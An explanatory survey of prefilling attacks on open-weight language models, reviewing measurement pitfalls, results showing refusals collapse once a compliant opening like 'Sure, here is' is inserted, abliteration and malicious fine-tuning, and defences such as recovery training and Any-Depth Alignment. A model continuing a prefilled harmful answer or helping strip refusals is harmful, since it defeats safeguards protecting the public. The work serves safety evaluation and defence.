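# Assistant-turn prefilling and the safety evaluation of open-weight models

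## What prefilling is and what a standard safety test measures

Prefilling means writing the first words of a language model's reply so that the model continues from them. Programmers use it, for instance, to get an answer in a fixed format. It also affects safety, because a model that refuses a harmful request when it writes the whole reply may continue an answer that someone else has begun. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have all released such models. The usual safety test for these models does not include prefilling.

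### How a model writes a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this probability as

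$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $M$ is the model, $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the next token of the reply and $y_{<t}$ is all of the reply so far. The expression has no term for who wrote $y_{<t}$. Normally the model did, but the calculation runs the same way if a person typed it.

Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, explains in *Chat templates* that a chat is still one sequence of tokens. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text and then train it further on conversations in a fixed format, called the chat template. The template marks which words come from the system (standing instructions from whoever set up the chatbot), the user and the assistant (the model). Templates vary, even between chat models that share a base model, and a model performs much worse with the wrong markers.

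In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system message describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts a marker before each message and ends with a marker that opens the assistant turn, which holds the model's reply. The model then explains, in pirate dialect, that helicopters are not food. Without the last marker, it might continue the user's message instead.

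In that example the assistant turn is empty when the model starts. Prefilling puts some text there first. In another of Hugging Face's examples the user asks for an answer in JSON, a common data format, and the programmer begins the reply with an opening brace and the label for a name. The likeliest continuation is a name and the rest of the record, so the model supplies them. In symbols, the programmer fixes the first $k$ tokens as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model's own writing begins with a token drawn from $P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$. (Engineers also use "prefilling" for the stage in which a model processes its input and stores intermediate results. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, separate the two senses, and only the first matters here.)

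Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to recommend prefilling in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* as a way to skip preambles, enforce formats and keep a character consistent in role-play. For people who run a model themselves, prefilling is a documented feature of Hugging Face's software. The feature can also prefill the start of the reasoning, which is the text some models write to work through a request before their final answer.

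Prefilling can also push a model towards refusing, though this makes it a crude safeguard. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that an agent built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused every harmful task in one benchmark when its replies began with a prefilled refusal, but also refused far too many harmless tasks in two others.

### What the standard test counts

After a model's main training, developers train it further on how to reply. The part of this work that teaches it to decline harmful requests is called refusal training. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it towards the replies that people preferred.

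To check the result, testers mostly run what can be called a chat-template evaluation, in which they write only the user's text, and perhaps the system's, and the model writes its whole reply. This puts the tester in the position of someone typing into a chat window. In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an earlier study of attacks, by Zou and colleagues (2023), also assumed that the attacker could write in the user's slot but add nothing after it. Vega and colleagues thought this assumption was reasonable for closed models but unnecessary for models that anyone can download.

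The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It means little unless readers also know how many times each request was tried and who or what judged the answers.

The number of attempts strongly affects the measured success rate of an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results from a web-browsing test with ten attack strings per scenario. It gives success rates both per attempt and per scenario, counting a scenario as a success if at least one of the ten attempts works. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the rate per scenario would be nearly 10%. With 115 attempts, it would be about 69%. Struppek and colleagues made that many attempts at each request with prefilling and, for a fair comparison, the same number without it.

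The judge is often a model used to decide whether an answer is harmful, called a judge model. Older studies searched for phrases typical of refusals instead, and the two methods can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues scored one simple prompt-based attack on the open-weight model Vicuna at 87% with a judge model and 28% with a phrase search. For the same attack on another model, the scores were 24% with the judge model and 81% with the phrase search. One cause is that models sometimes attach a disclaimer to a harmful answer, which a phrase search counts as a refusal.

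Judge models make a similar mistake. Vega and colleagues labelled answers both by hand and with Llama Guard, a model built to classify unsafe text. Their strongest attack on Llama-2 7B had a success rate of 66% by Llama Guard's labels and 91% by the human labels. They suspected that Llama Guard gave too much weight to apologetic phrases. The human figure has weaknesses too, since a single author did the labelling and counted any answer with substantial harmful content as a success, even if the model backed out afterwards. They also noticed that some "successful" answers were vague or possibly wrong. A high attack success rate therefore shows that a model complied, but is weaker evidence of how much a malicious user would gain.

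### Early results

Published tests of prefilling on downloaded models go back to October 2023, when Zhang and colleagues forced four open-weight models to begin their replies with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is". The models often went on to answer harmful requests. The method also interfered with words later in the reply, so the main rates reported do not isolate the effect of the opening.

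Vega and colleagues published a cleaner comparison in December. They gave Llama-2 and Vicuna chat models 485 harmful requests, first in the normal format and then with part of the reply already written.

| Model and judge | Normal format | Generic affirmative opening | Stronger opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, human | 0.4% | 35% | 91% |
| Llama-2 13B, Llama Guard | 0% | 23% | 51% |
| Vicuna 7B, Llama Guard | 6% | 85% | 86% |

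A chat-template evaluation would have rated both Llama-2 models close to perfect and Vicuna only a few points lower, although prefilling a generic opening undid most of Vicuna's refusals and only a minority of Llama-2's. The standard score therefore hid both the general weakness and how much it differed between models. These models are old, but the weakness has lasted. Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers from all 50 of the more recent open-weight models they tested.

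In 2025, Li and colleagues tested prefilling on hosted models. They found six that accepted prefilled replies, including DeepSeek V3, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 and two of Claude. OpenAI had stopped supporting the feature after GPT-3.5 Turbo. When every request used the same opening, a judge model put the attack's success rate at 57% for DeepSeek V3 and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Openings tuned to each request raised the rates to almost 100% and 12%. Claude's replies often stopped after a few words, so the researchers suspected that a separate output filter on Anthropic's servers was cutting them off. If they were right, Claude's low rates are partly due to the filter and not only to the model.

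### Who controls the assistant turn

Whether prefilling is a threat depends on where the model runs. In the table, "API" means an interface that customers' programs use to send requests to a hosted model.

| Setting | Who can write the opening of the reply | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own app | The developer; users write only their own messages | The developer |
| An API without prefilling | Nobody but the model | The company running the API |
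| A third-party host that allows prefilling | Any customer of the host | The host |
| A self-hosted model | Whoever runs it | Nobody else |

Vega and colleagues observed that an app or API can prevent prefilling by not letting users write in the assistant turn, whether its model is open or closed. A company can therefore build a reasonably safe chatbot on an open-weight model. A chat-template evaluation describes that chatbot's safety fairly well, at least as far as prefilling is concerned, but it doesn't describe the safety of the same weights run on someone's own computer.

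The maker of a closed model seems able to extend its restrictions on prefilling to third-party hosts. Databricks, a data company, serves Claude to its own customers. On its forum, a single user, cormierjohn, reported in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* that requests to Claude Opus 4.7 failed with an error message that the model does not support prefilling. The publisher of an open-weight model has much less control over hosts, because any host can download the weights and set its own rules.

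Self-hosting also removes the other outside defences. Struppek and colleagues note that closed models can sit behind input and output filters, but someone running a model locally can switch such filters off. The developer also loses oversight of users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which detected and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its own systems.

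### How Anthropic withdrew prefilling

Even when Anthropic recommended prefilling, it did not offer it with extended thinking, its name for a longer reasoning stage. Anthropic began withdrawing prefilling more generally with Claude Opus 4.6, which its *Release notes* for 5 February 2026 list as not supporting prefilled assistant messages. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the change covers Claude 4.6 and later models, for which the API returns an error if a request includes a prefill. Earlier models still accept prefilling.

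Anthropic has given two explanations. In its prompting guide, it says that newer models follow instructions well enough that most former uses of prefilling no longer require it, and that a separate feature now enforces output formats. The guide lists steering around unnecessary refusals among those former uses, so developers with legitimate purposes had been using prefilling to get past refusals too. In the system card, Anthropic calls the mechanism "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

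After the change, customers can still write complete earlier turns for the assistant, so they can send a made-up conversation in which the model appears to have cooperated with misuse. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to this, though less so than other models.

Anthropic also kept prefilling for its own testing. The automated auditor that probes its models before release can still write the start of a reply, and Anthropic instructs the model that scores the results not to treat what follows as an opportunity for real-world misuse. That instruction is sensible for a closed model whose customers cannot prefill, but it would be a mistake for an open-weight model, which any user can prefill.

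Anthropic could make this change because every request to Claude goes through a server that Anthropic or a partner controls. Requests to a model with published weights don't have to go through the publisher's server. The publisher can recommend a chat template and ship software that enforces it, but the person running the model can use other software, and the publisher can't change copies already downloaded. Its remaining options are to train the model to refuse even after a compliant opening, or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

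### Two other ways past a refusal

Prefilling changes only the text from which the model continues, not the weights. The attacker needs a running copy of the model and control of the assistant turn. Vega and colleagues generated each opening automatically in about a second and expected that a person could write one in under a minute, whereas attacks that search for a special prompt by computer take one or two hours per request.

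In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that controlled refusal. Erasing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Abliteration makes the erasure permanent by editing the weights directly. It requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers, so it is simpler than retraining, though it takes more skill than prefilling.

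Only one person has to edit the model, because others can then download the edited version, which answers harmful requests in the ordinary chat format. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Many of these may be variants of the same few originals, but a user who wants an edited version of a popular model probably has to do little more than download one.

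The same experiments show that a result can depend heavily on the model's default system text. The edited Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 22.6% with that text and 79.9% without it. For Alibaba's Qwen 7B, however, the rates were similar, at 79.2% with its default text and 74.8% without it. Arditi and colleagues concluded that testing with the default system text makes sense for models behind an API, but less sense where attackers hold the weights and can leave the text out.

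Malicious fine-tuning is further training of a released model to remove its refusals or add a dangerous skill. It is usually the most demanding of these methods because it takes computing power, suitable data and some competence, but how much it takes depends heavily on the aim. Vega and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which a few carefully chosen examples were enough to remove refusals. Teaching a model something dangerous that it does not know requires data on that subject and more training. Prefilling and abliteration cannot do this, because they only give access to what the model has already learned.

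## Why refusals fail once an answer has begun, and attempts to fix it

Two probabilities explain most of the gap between a chat-template evaluation and a test with prefilling. Let $q$ be the chance that a model begins its reply to a harmful request by complying, and let $r$ be the chance that it still refuses after a compliant opening. In a chat-template evaluation, the model gives a harmful answer only if it opens by complying and then carries on. With prefilling, the tester supplies the opening, so only the second step remains:

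$$\text{chat-template rate} = q(1-r) \qquad\qquad \text{prefill rate} \approx 1-r$$

If $q = 0.02$ and $r = 0.1$, the attack success rate is 1.8% in the first test and 90% in the second.

The standard score is very weak evidence about $r$. A model with $q = 0.036$ and $r = 0.5$ would also score 1.8%, but its prefill rate would be 50%. Training that halves $q$ also halves the standard score but leaves the prefill rate unchanged. A developer who tracks only the standard score could therefore report steady progress while the model remains just as vulnerable to prefilling.

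Repeated attempts narrow the gap, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent, because $q$ varies between requests. If a model always answers 2% of requests and never begins to answer the rest, extra attempts don't narrow the gap at all.

The model also treats $r$ as a single number, although an inserted opening may differ from one that the language model would write itself. When a language model complies without a prefill, the request is probably one that it treats as borderline, whereas prefilling forces a compliant opening onto requests that it would firmly refuse. The wording of the opening also affects $r$. Dividing Llama-2 7B's success rate in the normal format (0.4%) by its rates with Vega and colleagues' generic and stronger openings (35% and 91%) gives a $q$ of about 1.1% or 0.4%. But $q$ describes what the language model does when nothing is inserted, so it cannot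 depend on the inserted wording, and $r$ must differ between the two openings. A prefill rate therefore applies only to the openings tested, and others could give a higher or lower rate.

### Safety training that reaches only the first few tokens

The standard explanation for a low $r$ comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The study used Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, which are now old models, with 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The chat versions of both models refused very uniformly. Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

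Qi and colleagues then prefilled short refusals into the base models, which had received no safety training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a prefill, and to between 2% and 16% with one, depending on the phrase. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. Base models are trained on ordinary text, in which people who begin by declining rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal, which lowers $q$ but leaves $r$ unchanged.

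To check whether training had produced this shortcut, the researchers fed complete harmful answers to each chat model and its base model, and measured how far the two models' predictions differed at every token. The differences were large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

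They illustrate the problem with an extreme case. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is 1. The model would then never produce the answer by itself, but would always produce it if someone else typed the first token.

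The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies for supervised fine-tuning do not normally write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening to penalise.

Qi and colleagues think the same shallowness helps explain why malicious fine-tuning works so quickly. In one of their experiments, six small updates on harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the changes were concentrated in the predictions for the first few tokens.

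### What happens inside the model

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that the opening of a harmful answer does not stop a model from registering that the request is harmful, even when the model continues the answer. Kwon, an independent researcher, gave open-weight models a generic affirmative opening and counted refusals by phrase search.

| Model | Refusals in the normal format | Refusals after prefilling |
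|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 24% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 100% | 15% |

The last column is a direct estimate of $r$ for this opening. The 7B and 14B models kept a somewhat larger share of their refusals than the smaller models did, but still lost most of them. Across six affirmative openings, the share of refusals that remained ranged from 0% to 37%, which again shows that $r$ depends on the wording.

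A reply that isn't a refusal can still be harmless, so Kwon also examined what the models wrote. Of 50 sampled replies from the smallest Qwen model, 48 were not refusals, and 45 of those were coherent and harmful. For the 7B model, an automated check found harmful procedures in only 16% of replies. The check tends to undercount, but the model's true attack success rate may still be well below the 76% in the table.

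To test whether the models still detected harmful requests under attack, Kwon trained a simple classifier on their activations at the last token of the request. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the smallest Qwen model's activations scored 0.975 for requests that it answered under attack, 0.966 for requests that it refused and 0.055 for harmless ones. Kwon points out that text inserted in the reply cannot affect these scores, because the model processes text from left to right. The result is informative because the scores for harmful requests were already high before the reply began, and the model complied anyway.

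Kwon then tried to restore refusals by taking the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and adding it again while the model processed the reply. This restored refusals for 41% of requests when applied over the whole stretch tested, and for 42% when applied over only the first half. Over only the second half, it restored 6%, even at double strength. Random directions of the same size restored about 14% in a closely related run, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

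The "first half" covers only the inserted opening and about the first seven tokens the model wrote, because the stretch tested ended 18 tokens after the opening. The result therefore does not mean that a model can change course until halfway through a long answer. It fits Qi and colleagues' account but makes the critical period a little longer, since restoring the signal at a single position brought back only 9%.

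Kwon also tested whether the inserted opening works by defeating something that safety training has built. Models use attention to draw on earlier tokens when they predict the next one. When Kwon blocked the first few generated tokens from attending to the opening, refusals in the smallest Qwen chat model rose from 3% to 24%. In a control that blocked the same amount of attention to other text, refusals stayed at about 1%.

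The base version of this model has no safety training, so it has no trained refusal for the opening to override. In the base model, the same block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A 7B base model gave similar results. The opening evidently affects a model without safety training in much the same way, and Kwon concludes that it works mainly because language models continue the text in front of them. Safety training seems to add a weak tendency to return to refusal. When the block took probability away from compliant words, the chat model moved about eight times as much of it to refusal words as the base model did.

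This is good evidence for a mechanism in small models, and the controls are unusually thorough for a single-author paper. Several striking early results failed these controls, and Kwon reports those failures. But most of the detailed experiments cover only two chat models of under 4 billion parameters, and the return of refusals did not replicate cleanly in the 7B chat model. Much larger models might have a stronger pull towards refusal.

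If Kwon is right, developers cannot expect to train away a model's tendency to continue an opening, because it comes from the same ability that makes a language model useful. They can train a stronger tendency to stop, or add a separate check, such as a classifier that reads only the request. An inserted reply cannot affect that classifier, but anyone who runs the weights can leave it out, as they can other outside filters.

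### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried training the model on examples of the missing behaviour. Each example contained a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Such text reads oddly and people are unlikely to write it, so ordinary training data lacks it.

They used 256 such examples to train Llama-2 7B Chat further. Half the time the refusal came at the very start, as in ordinary safety training. Otherwise it came after a harmful opening of between 1 and 100 tokens. To stop the model from changing its other behaviour, they mixed in harmless instructions with the answers that it already gave. The training minimised

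$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(s \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $s$ is the refusal, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $x'$ and $y'$ are a harmless instruction and its answer. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse after a bad start, and the second falls as it becomes more likely to repeat its old harmless answers. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, so the harmless examples counted for more.

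| Length of the harmful opening | Attack success rate before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

In the simple model, $r$ at 40 tokens rose from 0.43 to about 0.95. Retraining seemed to reduce the quality of ordinary answers only slightly. In a general comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the original Llama-2's answers 51.8% of the time and the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time. But a model could do well on this comparison and still needlessly refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

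The test was also fairly easy, because every opening was shorter than the longest ones used in training. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the retrained model's safety less than the original's, but malicious fine-tuning still worked.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies in planned stages. It reports that, averaged over three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and the 100th token 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on such pairs did. Staged training also improved resistance to prefilling.

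*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes training reasoning models to recover when they start from deliberately flawed reasoning. The training pairs harmful requests with reasoning that favours compliance, and harmless requests with reasoning that favours refusal. Including both seems sensible, because a model that practises only recovering from compliance may learn to refuse too often.

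### Checking again during the reply

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) examined, among other questions, how far into a harmful answer recovery training still works. They had a deliberately misaligned model write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled the first part of these answers, from a few dozen tokens up to 2,500, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal.

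Recovery training helped with short openings but became less effective as the openings got longer. It was also easy to undo. A Gemma-2 9B model with recovery training refused about 90% of the time after a 100-token opening, but 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions reduced that to about 10%. Users of open-weight models do this kind of training for innocent reasons, so they could undo the recovery training without knowing about it.

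Any-Depth Alignment leaves the model's weights unchanged and relies on a side effect of ordinary safety training. Models mostly learn to refuse immediately after the marker that opens the assistant turn, so the marker comes to prompt a judgement about harm. The software running the model pauses at intervals during the reply, makes a temporary copy of the text so far and adds the marker to the copy. In the simpler version, the model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the real reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the reply continue. The second version applies a small classifier to the model's activations at the inserted marker to decide whether to stop.

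The table shows results for Gemma-2 9B. The middle column shows the range across four sets of harmful requests, and the last column uses XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Method | Refusals after a 500-token harmful opening | Needless refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, short continuation | 79–94% | 6.2% |
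| Any-Depth Alignment, classifier | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

Recovery training did not make Gemma-2 refuse more harmless requests here, though Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that it did with Llama-2. The 0.4% for Any-Depth Alignment appears to count only the harmless requests flagged by the method's own checks. In use, the model would also make its ordinary refusals, so the 0.4% is probably a small addition to the 14% rather than a reduction from it.

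A 500-token opening is a severe but slightly artificial test, because someone who can supply that much of a harmful answer already has part of what they wanted. Long openings are most useful for showing whether a model has learned to recognise harm in general or only to back out near the start of an answer. Much of what recovery-trained models have learned seems to be the latter.

The classifier version also kept working well after further training. After 1,000 steps on harmless data, it still stopped more than 99% of replies with 100-token openings, and after training on harmful data, it stopped roughly 90% on Gemma-2. The signal of harm therefore seems to last longer in the model's activations than in its behaviour.

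Open-weight models are harder to protect this way because the checks are part of the software, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone who controls the software can switch them off. Any-Depth Alignment could still make a hosted service considerably safer without slowing it much.

### Testing on openings that the model has not seen

Another possible weakness of recovery training is that a model might learn to distrust only the particular openings in its training data. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at J.P. Morgan Chase, is mainly a defence against abliteration, but one part of its training rewards the model for refusing after an affirmative opening. To guard against this weakness in their test, the researchers drew the training openings from a pool of 86 and kept the test openings separate.

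In eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, INSEP reduced the average harmfulness of answers under prefilling, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1, from 0.339 to 0.036, though these averages do not convert directly into attack success rates. The repair therefore carried over to unfamiliar wording. The test openings were still short and affirmative, like those in training, so the result does not show that INSEP would hold against the long harmful openings used to test Any-Depth Alignment.

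Training on openings accounts for only part of the improvement. On Qwen2.5 7B, the full method reduced the harm score from 0.101 to 0.022. Without this training, Brugere and colleagues measured a score of 0.062. Adding the training to ReFAT, a rival defence that does poorly against prefilling, cut its score from 0.532 to 0.199. This suggests that developers could add it to other methods, though the protection would be less complete.

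INSEP increased needless refusals much more on some models than on others. On Qwen2.5 7B, the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that were refused rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. On OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from 4.3% to 11.1%. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest rate with INSEP, at nearly 22%, while none of the eight models exceeded about 10% without a defence. An average over models would hide these differences, so a developer would have to measure the increase on the model it planned to release.

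Safety scores should be reported with these side effects, because a model that refuses nearly everything will pass any test that counts only harmful answers. A defence called latent adversarial training had an average harm score of only 0.003 under prefilling, far better than INSEP's, but the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 trained with it refused about 87% of harmless requests.

INSEP offers little protection against an attacker who retrains the model. After 100 steps of malicious fine-tuning, the Llama 3.2 model with INSEP had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) is similarly cautious about current training methods in general. It compared three ways of teaching refusal on three models of about 8 to 9 billion parameters. No single method spread refusal widely through the model while also preserving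 general ability and leaving the behaviour easy to correct with small edits.

Of these repairs, a publisher can build only recovery training and INSEP into the weights, so only those two still work against someone who prefills and does nothing else. This is useful because prefilling takes so little effort. But the evidence for both comes from fairly small models, and later training can remove the protection.

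### Whether models notice inserted text

A model might also resist prefilling because it can tell that someone else wrote part of its reply. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies this ability and distinguishes detection, in which the model correctly says that text was inserted, from resistance, in which it returns to the position it would normally take.

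Harmful requests would have confused the two, since a model may back out of a harmful answer simply because it is harmful. The researchers therefore used 1,527 trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

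When asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position. It never identified its own text as inserted. With more helpful questioning, its detection rate for inserted reasoning rose to 95%, so the lower figures understate what the model can do.

Detection and resistance were largely separate, with a correlation of only 0.08 across models. Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign. Differences in writing style mainly affected detection, while resistance depended mostly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference.

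In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked the models to continue. Of 14 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever commented on the replacement without being asked, and they did so rarely.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, prefilled responses to harmful requests in ten open-weight models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each model answered, they asked it whether it had meant to give that answer or had done so by accident. Where prefilling had changed whether the model refused, the models said that an average of 25.3% of the resulting answers were intended. The rates varied widely, and models with fewer than 8 billion parameters showed little or no ability to tell prefilled answers from their own.

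The other three-quarters of the answers are weaker evidence of awareness than they seem. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the larger Qwen3 models nearly always said no, whether or not anyone had. When models disowned an answer, they mostly cited safety. After the researchers applied abliteration, the difference between prefilled and natural answers almost disappeared. The models seem to disown these answers largely because they recognise them as harmful, with little knowledge of where the words came from.

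Better self-reporting does not make a model safer either. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim trained nine of the models to describe their prefilled answers more accurately. The descriptions improved, but the attack success rate under prefilling rose on most of the models. The model is also asked about the harmful answer only after the attacker already has it.

Awareness matters more for the validity of tests. If a model refuses because it detects that the opening isn't its own, the test measures $r$ for detectable openings. An attacker's openings might lack the same cues and give a lower $r$, in which case the test would make the model look safer than it is.

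Some of the cues come from the testing software. In one set of transcripts, the software added hidden formatting tags to the assistant's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages were not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often it disowned the text.

The problem is worse for tests of how a model itself behaves, in which the tester writes the start of some misbehaviour and watches whether the model continues. In 88% of such transcripts, Opus 4.5 said when asked that it had not written the earlier turns. Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of the model misbehaving for comparison, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly deny misconduct that was its own. Even so, a model that stops because it detects that someone else started the misbehaviour may still continue misbehaviour of its own.

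The distortion is probably small at present in tests of misuse with open-weight models. Models rarely comment on inserted text, and most of those Kwon tested continued it. The problem could grow as models get better at recognising their own writing. Wang and colleagues recommend that testers report detection and resistance separately and make inserted text more realistic where the stakes are high. If a newer model gets a low prefill rate, testers should also check that it still refuses when they remove accidental cues such as stray formatting.

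## Fifty open-weight models tested with and without prefilling

Most of the experiments described so far covered a few small or old models. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published a much larger comparison, which ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists for that year. They tested 50 open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai, with 0.6 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They gave each model the same harmful requests with and without prefilling.

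Thirteen of the 50 are base models, which have no refusal training. Even without prefilling, these models gave harmful answers to 70% to 98% of requests when given enough tries, so an attack had few refusals to overcome. The evidence about refusals comes from the other 37 models.

### The requests, the prefills and the judges

The main set of requests was ClearHarm, which has 179. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, describe how they made it. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose categories of request that a model should refuse, and chose five: biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. Claude then wrote the requests, with encouragement to avoid anything that also has a legitimate use. (Adam Gleave worked on both ClearHarm and the prefilling study.)

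The restriction to requests with no legitimate use matters because older sets contain many requests that a model might properly answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of attacks. Of the ten about political activities, they thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high attack success rate on such a set may only mean that the model is helpful.

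ClearHarm mostly avoids this problem, but it is small and narrow. One model wrote all 179 requests in a single conversation. With that few requests, the sampling error on a rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points in either direction, so differences of a few points between models mean very little.

Struppek and colleagues used 23 types of prefill, from a generic affirmative opening to much more effective ones, and wrote five variants of each type for every request. This gave 115 prefilled answers per request, or about 20,600 per model. Two judge models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, then rated the answers. In the headline figures, an answer counts as harmful only if both judges rated it harmful.

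The study reports two success rates. Let $h_{isv}$ be 1 if both judges rate as harmful the answer to request $i$ with variant $v$ of prefill type $s$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ requests:

$$\text{best type} = \max_{s}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v}\,h_{isv} \qquad\qquad \text{any type} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{s,v}\,h_{isv}$$

For the best-type rate, the attacker must use one type for every request, with five tries at each. For the any-type rate, the attacker can try all 23 types on each request and succeeds if at least one of the 115 answers is harmful. If one type worked on half of the requests and another worked only on the other half, the best-type rate would be 50% and the any-type rate 100%.

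### Why the test without prefilling also gets 115 tries

Extra tries raise a success rate by themselves. If each try independently has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 0.3%, this chance is 1.5% for five tries and about 29% for 115. A prefill with no effect could therefore seem to raise the success rate almost a hundredfold if the attacker had 115 tries with it and one without.

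Published comparisons have made this mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a new attack on Llama-2 13B scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack was tried 392 times on each request and the older one only once. They also sent Llama-2 7B plain requests 50 times each, with the model set to vary its replies more than usual, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

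Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend giving plain requests the same settings and number of tries as the attack. Struppek and colleagues did this by collecting 115 answers to each request without a prefill. For the best-type comparison, they split these into 23 groups of five and used the group with the highest success rate. This gives both sides the same small advantage from picking the best of 23 results.

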